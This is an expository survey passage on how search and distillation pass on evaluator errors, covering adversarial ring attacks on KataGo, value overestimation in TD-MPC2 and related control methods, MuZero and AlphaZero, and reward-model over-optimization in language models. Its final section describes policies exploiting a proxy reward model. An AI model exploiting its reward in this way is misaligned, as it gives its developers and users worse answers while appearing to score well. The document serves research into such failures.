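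With 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. Over the nine rounds, training took 282 GPU-days for the victim and 5,114 for the adversaries.

The network was much weaker without its search. During these training games the victim searched 300 visits per move, and its policy head learned from those searches, which usually found the correct defence. But every version of the victim was still easy to attack at a single visit, where the network plays with almost no help from search. In the ninth round, the victim won about 97 per cent of its training games throughout, while its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49 to 74 per cent. Distillation was transferring the correction from the search to the network, but slowly and incompletely.

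The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training it and the adversaries it descended from used 26 per cent as much computing as training the victim.

The adversary had the advantage of starting from eight earlier rounds of attacks. To see what an attacker would find without them, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version of the original one, which had not yet discovered rings. It still found a cyclic attack. They named the attack after atari, the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because the adversary leaves many of its own stones in that state.

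The atari adversary gets the victim to build its ring partly out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. It is normally a secure connection, because if the opponent plays on one point, the owner can play on the other. Late in the game the adversary threatens to split a joint. The victim connects it, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any of several adversary stones nearby.

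This adversary used 5 per cent as much computing as its victim, and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another new adversary, which opens the game by passing several times, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97 per cent at 4,096 visits against the unrepaired network, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat when it searches heavily. It is uncertain how much harder, because progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

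The repair also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points below the network it started from, though still clearly superhuman.

All nine adversaries in the series attacked rings, and they differed mostly in the shape of the adversary's own group inside the ring. This group was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds, and a diamond of four stones in the last. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who can defend against one of these adversaries could almost certainly defend against all of them. The victim, however, had to learn to defend against them more or less one at a time.

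### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and the other Go programs that lose to the cyclic attack all use convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches and spread information to distant points only through many layers. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on larger groups. A vision transformer can relate any two parts of the board within one layer, and *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, says they hoped this would help with rings.

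Researchers trained a transformer from scratch by self-play, following a recipe similar to KataGo's. Using 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, and they estimated that it was as strong as a top human player. But the original cyclic adversary, without any further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, compared with the 563 used to train the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

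| Repair | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
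| Nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the earlier adversaries from which each one was trained.

The team also set up a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position nearly correctly.

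A reader of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the attacks might only postpone the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect, so the search never explores it. Wu replied that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer are still attacks on cyclic groups. Distance seems to matter, since more search helps the victim, but it doesn't easily explain why changing one stone in the example above moves the estimate by 78 points.

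The design of the network may still be part of the cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network reduced the average probability that the cyclic adversary's attack succeeds from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. Its designers left other adversarial strategies to future work, so the result is comparable to KataGo's success against the original adversary before anyone trained a new one. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer also became vulnerable at a somewhat higher playing strength than a small convolutional network they trained for comparison. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

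### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Tseng and colleagues infer that "a likely remaining candidate is the self-play training process". They suggest that an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning may give a program little reason to explore, so the program could settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. Elsewhere they are more cautious and say that the shared weakness comes from either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally.

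Some of their results fit the suspicion well. The transformer learned only from its own games, so it cannot have picked up the blind spot from KataGo's. Its vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of decreasing as it grew stronger. The small convolutional network followed the same pattern. More self-play did not correct the error, although both programs kept learning from the results of finished games.

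Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer showed that convolution is not necessary for the blind spot, but it did not show that self-play is the cause. The program still trained against copies of itself, but its policy head also still learned from search and its value head from game results. The transformer also kept KataGo's board features as inputs and its output layers. These shared parts remain possible causes alongside self-play.

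The nine rounds of attack and defence come closer to testing the self-play explanation, because the victim played nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent unlike itself. The weakness persisted, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. But the test is weak, because the victim met one new adversary at a time, all the adversaries attacked rings, and the victim had learned to judge groups in many millions of ordinary games before the first adversary appeared. A stronger test would train a program from the start against a varied population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues describe methods that maintain a population of strategies as promising, but they did not try them in Go.

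Distillation is also untested as a cause, because nobody in these experiments trained the same network without having it imitate a search. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one network by self-play for the same number of games. One copy would learn its move probabilities from the search's visit counts, and the other only from which moves led to wins. If adversaries with equal budgets beat both copies by attacking rings, distillation would not be necessary for the weakness. If only the copy that imitated search had the weakness, distillation would be the most likely cause.

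Indirect evidence suggests that distillation is not the whole cause. KataGo's value head also misjudges rings, although it learns from game results rather than from the search's move probabilities. Distillation may still contribute to the value head's errors, because the policy and value heads share most of their layers and the search chose the moves in those games.

Agents that never imitated a search also have similar weaknesses. Researchers had earlier trained adversaries that beat simulated humanoid fighters, which had learned by self-play without tree search. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied small games, including a simplified form of poker, in which an attacker removes some of the agent's actions. The damage was −0.975 for agents trained by self-play and −0.841 for agents trained against a fixed opponent. These agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action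 directly from play, so no distilled search was involved. Self-play made them somewhat more vulnerable, but removing an agent's actions is very different from luring a Go program into forming a ring.

### Correction by results, one attack at a time

The repairs support the claim that game results correct an evaluator, at least in the positions that training reaches. Every fixed attack that Wu or Tseng and colleagues added to the training games soon became much less effective. The victim in the nine-round experiment needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round to learn its defence. After losing enough games because of a mistake that had survived tens of millions of self-play games, the program stopped making it for one type of ring.

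The correction did not extend far beyond the games used in training. Learning that a ring around a large group is in danger did little to protect the program when the group inside was a small diamond. KataGo's evaluator learned about particular attacks rather than about rings in general, so an adversary could switch to a similar variant that training had not covered.

Computing power then becomes the limit. On average, each of the nine rounds took about 31 GPU-days to train the victim and 568 to train the adversary. If there were 100 variants of the cyclic attack and each needed its own round, finding them all would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the roughly 41,500 used to train the May 2024 KataGo network. Defending against them once found would take about 3,100. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose either finding attacks with less compute or using training methods that generalize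 better from a few of them. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack, so that the attacker could not practise against a fixed target.

The distilled policy benefits from a correction last, because it can imitate better moves only once the search has started to choose them. In the nine-round experiment, the player using search learned its defences well before the network without search did. Testing only the full program would therefore overstate how well the distilled policy had been repaired.

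### KataGo and robustness research since 2024

KataGo's news list for May and June 2025 reports better numerical stability and support for boards of up to 50 by 50. Version 1.16.5, from May 2026, mainly fixes bugs, and a later major release added support for transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that this change alone will remove the weakness, though their transformer was much smaller and weaker than KataGo's best networks. The May 2024 network appears to be the latest that anyone has publicly tested with a newly trained adversary, so it is unclear how later networks would do.

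Playing strength can also be a poor guide to robustness in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them, a difference the paper attributes to its search. It trained only one such learner per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

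## Planning with learned models in control tasks and in MuZero

A simulated robot learning to walk has no opponent, so control tasks bear on the dispute about distillation more directly than the Go attacks do. They also add a source of error, because most planners in these tasks must use a learned model to predict the results of their actions.

### How the planner uses the value function

Much of the work on this problem starts from TD-MPC2, a control method from 2023. One network turns the robot's sensor readings into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A second predicts the latent state that follows an action, and a third predicts the reward. A value function Q(z, a) estimates the total future reward after action a, and a policy π proposes actions.

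To choose an action, the planner samples 512 sequences of three actions, 24 of them from the policy, and gives each sequence the score

$$\sum_{h=0}^{2}\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h) + \gamma^3\, Q\big(z_3,\pi(z_3)\big)$$

where R is the predicted reward and γ, the discount, is 0.99. The planner averages the 64 best sequences, samples new ones around that average, and repeats this six times. The robot carries out only the first action, and then the planner starts again.

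The value function dominates this score. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the three predicted rewards add up to at most 2.97, while the discounted value of the final state can reach 97. If the value function overestimates that state, 97 per cent of the error carries into the plan's score.

TD-MPC2 trains its policy to output the actions with the highest Q-values, with a small bonus for variety, rather than distilling its planner into the policy. The planner collects all the training experience.

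### Why the overestimates survive

Q learns from the planner's experience by moving towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(z',\pi(z')\big)$$

Here r is the real reward that followed the planner's action, and the second term is Q's estimate for the action the policy would take next. If the planner takes a different action in that next state, no real reward ever tests the estimate. Because the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates, the untested ones tend to be too high.

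A small error of this kind can grow a great deal. Suppose Q overrates the planner's past actions by E on average, and the policy's preferred actions by a further δ because no data constrain them. Once training settles, the error in the estimate equals the error in the target:

$$E = \gamma\,(E+\delta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99, E is 99 times δ, so an excess of 0.2 in the untested actions raises the estimates everywhere by about 20, on a scale with a maximum of 100. If the robot sometimes tried the policy's actions, real rewards would push δ towards zero and E would shrink with it.

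Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured value overestimation in TD-MPC2. They compared the value function's estimate at the start of an episode with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner. The estimate was 15 per cent too high on a hopping robot with 4 action dimensions, 231 per cent too high on a simulated dog with 36, and 746 and 2,159 per cent too high on two tasks for a humanoid with 61. These percentages are large partly because a poor policy earns little on its own. The planner earns more, so the estimates exceed its returns by a smaller percentage. The overestimation occurred even though TD-MPC2 keeps five value networks and trains on the lower of two estimates, a standard defence against it.

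A toy world with six states shows how looking ahead can delay the correction of value errors. The value function overrates one of the two final states. An agent that looks one step ahead and starts on the left always takes the best route, which gives a reward of 10, so it never visits the overrated state and the error remains. When the agent starts on the right, the same error misleads it. An agent that simply followed the value function would have gone to the overrated state at once and learned its true value.

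Lin and colleagues also offer a theory of why the problem gets worse with training, but it proves less than they claim. One theorem bounds the performance lost through errors in the value function. With three steps of planning and a discount of 0.99, the bound weights those errors about a third as heavily as it does for a policy that follows the value function directly, which may be why TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite its overestimates. Another theorem bounds the gap between planner and policy after one round of training in terms of the gap in the previous round. At these settings, the bound multiplies the old gap by about 66. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, and it allows the gap to grow without showing that it does.

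Their experiments are better evidence. On the humanoid running task, the value error grew almost linearly over 2 million steps with a one-step planner. With a three-step planner, it grew faster at first and then slowed. A one-step planner should stay closer to the policy, so the gap between planner and policy is probably not the only cause of the error.

### Pulling the policy towards the planner

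The remedy in *TD-M(PC)²* takes fewer than ten lines of code. The policy still learns to choose actions with high values, but its loss now includes a term that penalizes actions the planner would have been unlikely to take:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + \beta\log\mu(a|s)\,\big]$$

The stored experience already includes the planner's distribution over actions, μ. The α term rewards variety, and β sets the strength of the penalty that pulls the policy towards the planner. This penalty stays off early in training, until the value estimates pass a threshold, because otherwise the policy can fail to explore.

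This reduced the overestimation on all four tasks measured. Average final performance more than doubled across 14 humanoid tasks but improved only slightly across seven other high-dimensional tasks. Lin and colleagues also tried pure imitation, in which the policy ignores the value function and learns only to match the planner. It did nearly as well on the two tasks they tested.

Distilling the planner reduced overestimation here, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the inheritance view. The planner had scored its plans with a value function that overestimated, so a policy that copied its choices might have been expected to copy the overestimation. But imitation makes the policy's actions resemble the planner's, so the targets for Q refer to actions the robot actually takes, and real rewards can correct them. This is the third view's mechanism, and it requires the robot to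 keep acting and the value function to keep learning.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo et al., 2025) goes further and replaces TD-MPC2's policy learning with imitation. Its method, BMPC, trains the policy to match the planner's whole distribution over actions. The planner then uses the improved policy to propose plans, as in expert iteration. Replanning every training example would take too much computation, so after every ten updates BMPC replans 20 stored examples and stores the new targets. That is 0.8 per cent of the examples it trains on, whereas similar methods replan about 99 per cent.

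In TD-MPC2, the policy alone performed about as well as the planner on a simple walking robot but much worse on the harder dog and humanoid tasks. In BMPC, the policy and planner performed almost equally. On the seven hardest tasks, BMPC needed 90,000 steps on average to reach a high score, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000.

Imitation might have helped by proposing better plans or by improving the value function, and Wang, Guo and colleagues tested these possibilities separately on two of the tasks. Performance did not improve when they added an imitating policy to TD-MPC2 only to propose plans and left the original policy to train the value function. Letting both policies propose plans did not help either. Performance rose when the imitating policy replaced the original one in the value function's training. The better policy therefore helped by giving the planner a better value function, although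 the evidence for this is indirect because they infer the value function's accuracy from the agent's performance.

Near-equality is also limited as evidence, because a policy that matches its planner has learned the planner's bad choices along with its good ones, and comparing the two cannot reveal a mistake they share. The returns are actual rather than estimated, so any mistakes BMPC's policy learned were outweighed on these tasks. But the policy was sensitive to old targets, and performance fell when the stored examples were replanned less often or never. As the inheritance view predicts, a policy that goes on imitating plans from an earlier, worse evaluator keeps some of that evaluator's choices until fresh plans replace them.

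### Agreement is not enough

Several later methods also pull the policy towards the planner. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) argue in *Beyond Policy Alignment* that this fixes only one part of the loop. Their method, PL-MPC, makes three changes to TD-M(PC)². The value function trains on up to three real rewards before it relies on its own estimate. The planner lowers the value of a plan's final state when the five value networks disagree about it. The policy imitates the planner's actions more strongly when they come from episodes with high real returns.

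The methods were tested on 13 humanoid tasks. The table gives the mean return on three of them and the average of the published means over all 13.

| Method | What the policy learns from | Run | Hurdle | Hard balance | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Value function | 196 | 86 | 102 | 362 |
| BMPC | Imitating the planner | 358 | 165 | 104 | 527 |
| BOOM | Value function, and imitation weighted by estimated value | 596 | 331 | 102 | 667 |
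| TD-M(PC)² | Value function, kept close to the planner | 852 | 199 | 98 | 674 |
| PL-MPC | As TD-M(PC)², plus imitation weighted by real returns | 658 | 466 | 387 | 702 |

TD-MPC2's figures come from public logs of 2 million steps and the others from runs of 3 million, which exaggerates TD-MPC2's deficit. The results behind the average are also uneven. PL-MPC beat TD-M(PC)² on eight tasks and lost on five, and its score of 387 on the hard balance task has a standard deviation of 255 across training runs.

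On that balance task, the three earlier methods that imitate or stay close to the planner all scored about 100, no better than TD-MPC2. Imitation cannot teach the policy to balance if the planner seldom does so. Removing any of the three additions lowered the score on this task, from 387 to 186 without the longer run of real rewards, 206 without the penalty for disagreement, and 272 without the weighting by returns. On the hurdle task, though, removing the longer run of real rewards raised the score from 466 to 530. These comparisons are only suggestive because scores varied so much between runs.

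BOOM imitates an action more strongly when its value function rates it highly, so an overrated action gets extra weight, whereas PL-MPC uses the episode's actual return. If distillation readily passed on the value function's errors, BOOM should do clearly worse than TD-M(PC)², which does not weight imitation by value, but their averages are almost the same. One possible reason is that BOOM's value function also keeps learning from real rewards, which limits how long any action stays overrated.

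The timing of imitation also matters. Delaying PL-MPC's return-weighted imitation from its usual start at 200,000 steps to 750,000 raised the score on a hard sitting task from 635 to 805 and on crawling from 855 to 971, but lowered it on hurdles from 466 to 414. Boyalakuntla and colleagues suspected that early imitation copies a planner that has not yet improved enough. Their study does not establish whether the value estimates became more accurate, because it tracks training statistics rather than the error of the estimates.

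The penalty for disagreement also cannot catch a blind spot that all five value networks share, and they all train on the same experience.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero's learned model works on a hidden state, which the network computes from the observations o. For each imagined action a it then predicts a reward and the next hidden state:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1},a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

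In Schrittwieser and colleagues' design, the hidden state s does not have to describe the screen or the board. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities correctly, an aim called value equivalence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a later version, EfficientZero, which also penalizes the model when its predicted hidden state differs from the one the network computes from the real next observation.

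A model trained in this way fits the behaviour that produced its data. But to improve on the current policy, a search has to estimate what would happen if the agent behaved differently. *What model does MuZero learn?* examined how far MuZero achieves value equivalence and how useful its model is for policy improvement. It found that the model generalized poorly when used to evaluate unseen policies, which limited how much planning with it could further improve the agent. The policy's probabilities reduced this problem by biasing the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate.

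This is evidence for the argument that a policy can make search less exposed to the model's errors by keeping it close to what the agent already does. The policy does not remove those errors, though, and keeping the search close to existing behavior also gives up some improvement.

MuZero's policy directed the search to places where the model was reliable, even though the policy learns from that search. This counters one objection to that argument, that a policy trained on a search's output cannot restrain the search for long. The likely reason is that MuZero keeps playing. When the policy comes to favour a new action, the agent takes it and the model trains on what follows, so the model's training data shifts with the policy. An agent that learned only from a fixed set of recordings would not have this safeguard. If its policy drifted towards actions that the model overrated, the search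 would drift towards them too.

### When AlphaZero's two heads disagree

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found that AlphaZero's policy and value heads contradict each other in many positions. For instance, the policy head may give its highest probability to one move while the value head gives a better estimate to the position after another. If the search simply passed the value head's errors to the policy, the two heads would tend to agree, even when both were wrong.

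The paper reports that the policy plays an optimal strategy but the value function generalizes poorly. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a dissertation that covers the same work, specifies that AlphaZero played the game perfectly with search, while the policy network and the value function were each far from optimal by themselves. The search masked their faults, so an evaluation of the full program would have missed them.

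This result is mixed evidence for the inheritance view. The policy did not inherit all of the value head's errors, since it often contradicted the value head. A search that reaches the end of a game can override a wrong estimate, and the policy then learns from the move the search chose. But the policy on its own had faults too, and we can't tell from a disagreement between the heads which one is wrong. Both heads can also be wrong at once, as KataGo's were about rings of stones.

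Grupen and colleagues then changed the training so that the agent sometimes chooses moves by the value head's estimates instead of the search's probabilities, which pushes the two heads toward agreement. A second change makes the value function more consistent. Together, the changes reduced disagreement between the heads by up to 76 per cent, average value error by up to 55 per cent, and the value head's generalization error by up to 50 per cent. These are best cases, and agreement alone would not make either head accurate. Still, value errors fell when the agent sometimes acted on its value estimates. The account of overestimation in TD-MPC2 would predict this, because acting on an estimate exposes its errors.

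### Distilled search for rearranging objects

*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) uses tree search in training but not in the finished robot. Its tasks include packing objects onto a shelf, where a careless early placement can leave no room for later objects. The policy starts from examples of moving a single object. During training, a tree search tries whole sequences of moves in a physics simulator, with the policy proposing grasps and placements and a value function estimating the chance that each leads to success. Both networks are then retrained on the search results, in two rounds.

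The policy does not learn which actions the search liked best. It learns from every step that the simulated robot could physically carry out, and if training is exact, the new policy at each searched state is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|o) \propto \pi(a|o)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is feasible}]$$

where o is what the robot observes. The evaluator affects the policy only indirectly, because the search explores more steps in the situations it scores highly. Saha and colleagues compared this with training the policy only on the steps of successful plans. The policy trained on all feasible steps gave 52.8 per cent success in later search, against 32.3 per cent for the other.

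That comparison is weaker than it looks. The spreads are 38.9 and 24.9 points, each larger than the difference, and the broader dataset was more than four times as large (8,655 examples against 1,868). The comparison also provides little evidence about overestimation, because the plans counted as successful did succeed in the simulator. The narrower dataset left out useful steps from plans that failed later, rather than including many overrated plans.

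The value function also learns from the simulator. Its target for a step is the share of finished branches below that step that reached the goal, so an overrated step gets a lower target once the search has followed it to a few failures. Beam search used a cruder score, keeping the plans that had made the most progress so far at each stage. In shelf packing, it solved 28 per cent of the training tasks, and networks trained on its plans solved 6.7 per cent of new ones. The full method solved 100 and 80 per cent respectively. Some of that difference may be because beam search found far fewer complete plans to learn from.

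Distillation left any remaining overestimation mostly in the value function, where it can still affect the robot. At test time the robot samples candidate actions from the policy and carries out the one with the highest estimated value. If it sampled 32 candidates, the batch size used in the search, and their errors were independent, the optimizer's curse would inflate the chosen action's estimated value by about two standard deviations of the error. Choosing by value still improved results. On new shelf-packing tasks, the policy alone succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time before distillation, 20.0 per cent after one round and 46.7 per cent after two. When the value function chose among its proposals, the one-round policy succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time, and 66.7 per cent with the second-round value function.

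Here too, the value targets count successes achieved with search, but the finished robot acts without tree search, so the value function is likely to overestimate what the robot can do. This would cause harm when the robot chooses a placement that works only if a careful search plans the later moves, such as one that leaves a narrow gap for the last object. Saha and colleagues intend the targets to reflect what search can achieve, because that is the improvement they want to distil. They do not report how often the robot fails in this way.

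The simulator is the part of the evaluator that nothing corrects. Saha and colleagues list as limitations that their method is sensitive to the simulator's accuracy and that a poor measure of progress could bias the search. On a real robot arm, the distilled system packed the shelf in two of three trials and cleared a table of dishes in one of three, while the policy it started from failed all six.

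## Language models trained on the outputs of search against a reward model

Saha and colleagues' robot learned from a simulator with uncorrected errors. Language models allow a closer test of how a frozen evaluator affects a distilled policy. Developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. The reward model usually stays fixed after training. A developer can use it to choose among several answers each time someone asks a question, or to train the language model so that its first answer already scores well. Both methods use the same evaluator, so we can compare the damage from training on its scores with the damage from searching against them.

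### How far best-of-n moves a model

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

This can change the model's distribution of answers only by a limited amount. Give each answer a rank u, the share of the model's own answers that score below it. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes an answer of rank u that many times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns. Since log u averages −1/n for those answers,

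$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives this expression as an upper bound on the divergence. The actual divergence is slightly smaller because a model can write the same answer twice. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that the difference is tiny when each answer is very unlikely. With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.6 for 4 answers, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

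The ratio nuⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the language model. If the reward model wrongly gives one answer in 10,000 a top score, best-of-100 returns such an answer about 1 per cent of the time. The language model's probabilities limit the search much as AlphaZero's policy limits PUCT, and the limit loosens as n grows.

### Selecting and training against the same reward model

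The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Each smaller model served as the proxy that a developer would use in practice. They then optimized a GPT-3 language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning (RL), which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

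With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The α terms describe the gain from optimizing, and the β terms describe the damage, which grows with distance. In the best-of-n formula, the net gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. In the RL formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails close to the starting point,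 where its slope is infinite.

RL needs much more KL than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to damage them. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL, because a model can change in many ways that add to the KL but affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. So the fact that the RL model moves a long way before it starts to exploit the proxy may not mean that RL protects against exploitation.

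The curves for RL and best-of-n were much closer when compared at equal proxy score. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so its answers were at first worse than best-of-n answers with the same proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak. Training a policy against the reward model therefore led to roughly as much exploitation as consulting the reward model for every question. This counts against any strong claim that a trained policy is safe from its evaluator's errors.

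Gao and colleagues' RL policy, however, learned from the scores of its own answers rather than by imitating the answers that best-of-n selected, so it was not distilled from search. In theory, the two methods should give similar policies. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n with a suitably large n approaches the best policy that RL could find within the same KL limit. Actual training can fall well short of this optimum, and most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no explicit KL penalty. When they added one, it made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL and had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

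They also tried a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Millidge expected a more capable amortized agent to be safer, and there is an opposing argument that a larger network copies errors more closely. Neither effect appeared, although two model sizes are too few to rule either out.

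### Which errors the language model learns

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a proxy can mislead. In one, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. If both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero, an answer's expected gold score is its proxy score multiplied by the same discount that Oren and colleagues apply to uncertain move values. The gold score then rises less than the proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

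They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They suggest, for example, that if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

Distillation should easily pass on an error such as a preference for long answers, because a network can readily learn to write more. This preference plays the same role as advanced pawns in the chess example.

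The usual remedy is to collect fresh human judgements during training, which fits the view that exploitation depends on whether errors are corrected. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, the effect of splitting the same total distance d into k equal stages and training a new reward model before each. If distances add up and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by β_RL·d·log k. This reduces only the damage described by β, so the loss from ordinary noise remains.

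### Later measurements of over-optimization

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, quality also rose and then fell with these methods. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the language model still learns from comparisons that measure quality imperfectly.

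Aouad and colleagues asked how much a developer can gain from a given number of comparisons, M. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped but had no simple formula for it. In the new theory, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. However a developer uses the comparisons, the average gain from a policy with KL at most K is no greater than

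$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit reflects how far the policy has moved. The second arises because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the quality of the rest. Since the bound holds for any policy that relies on the comparisons, it applies to both run-time search and a distilled network. If we ignore p and the constants, doubling the possible gain requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The bound explains why gains stop but does not by itself predict that quality will fall afterwards.

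They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues', and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, recording the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those peaks and a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, which is not a meaningful difference. Curves in √M and M fit much worse, at 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin when the labels were free of noise. The peak score clearly grows slowly with M, but the exact form of that growth is less certain.

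The follow-up provides less evidence about trained models because Aouad and colleagues never trained a language model against the proxy. They simulated RL by reweighting the 8,192 stored answers in favour of those with high proxy scores. They leave tests with real policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Training a model to give the best-of-n answer

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute because the model has to write n answers for each one it returns, so several groups have distilled it. A network that matched the best-of-n distribution exactly would produce answers with the same expected quality and reward-model score as best-of-n, so it would inherit all of the exploitation. Distillation can protect against exploitation only if the copy is imperfect, and the protection depends on whether the network fails to copy the errors or the improvements.

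We can't tell from a reward model's score alone how much of the real improvement and how much of the error a network has learned from search. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, each with standard deviation 1. The best of 100 answers then scores 3.55 on average, half of which (1.77) is real quality. If the errors come from a style that the network copies in full, while it learns only half of the real improvement, its answers will have an average score of 2.66 and an average quality of 0.89. If it learns all of the improvement and half of the error, its answers will have the same score but a quality of 1.77. Choosing the best of about 20 answers at run time also gives that score, with a quality of 1.33.

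Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method from Google DeepMind, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, both work out the probability that best-of-n gives to each answer and train a network towards it. When answers are individually improbable, the target is close to

$$\pi_{\text{bon}}(y) \approx n\,\pi(y)\,u(y)^{n-1}$$

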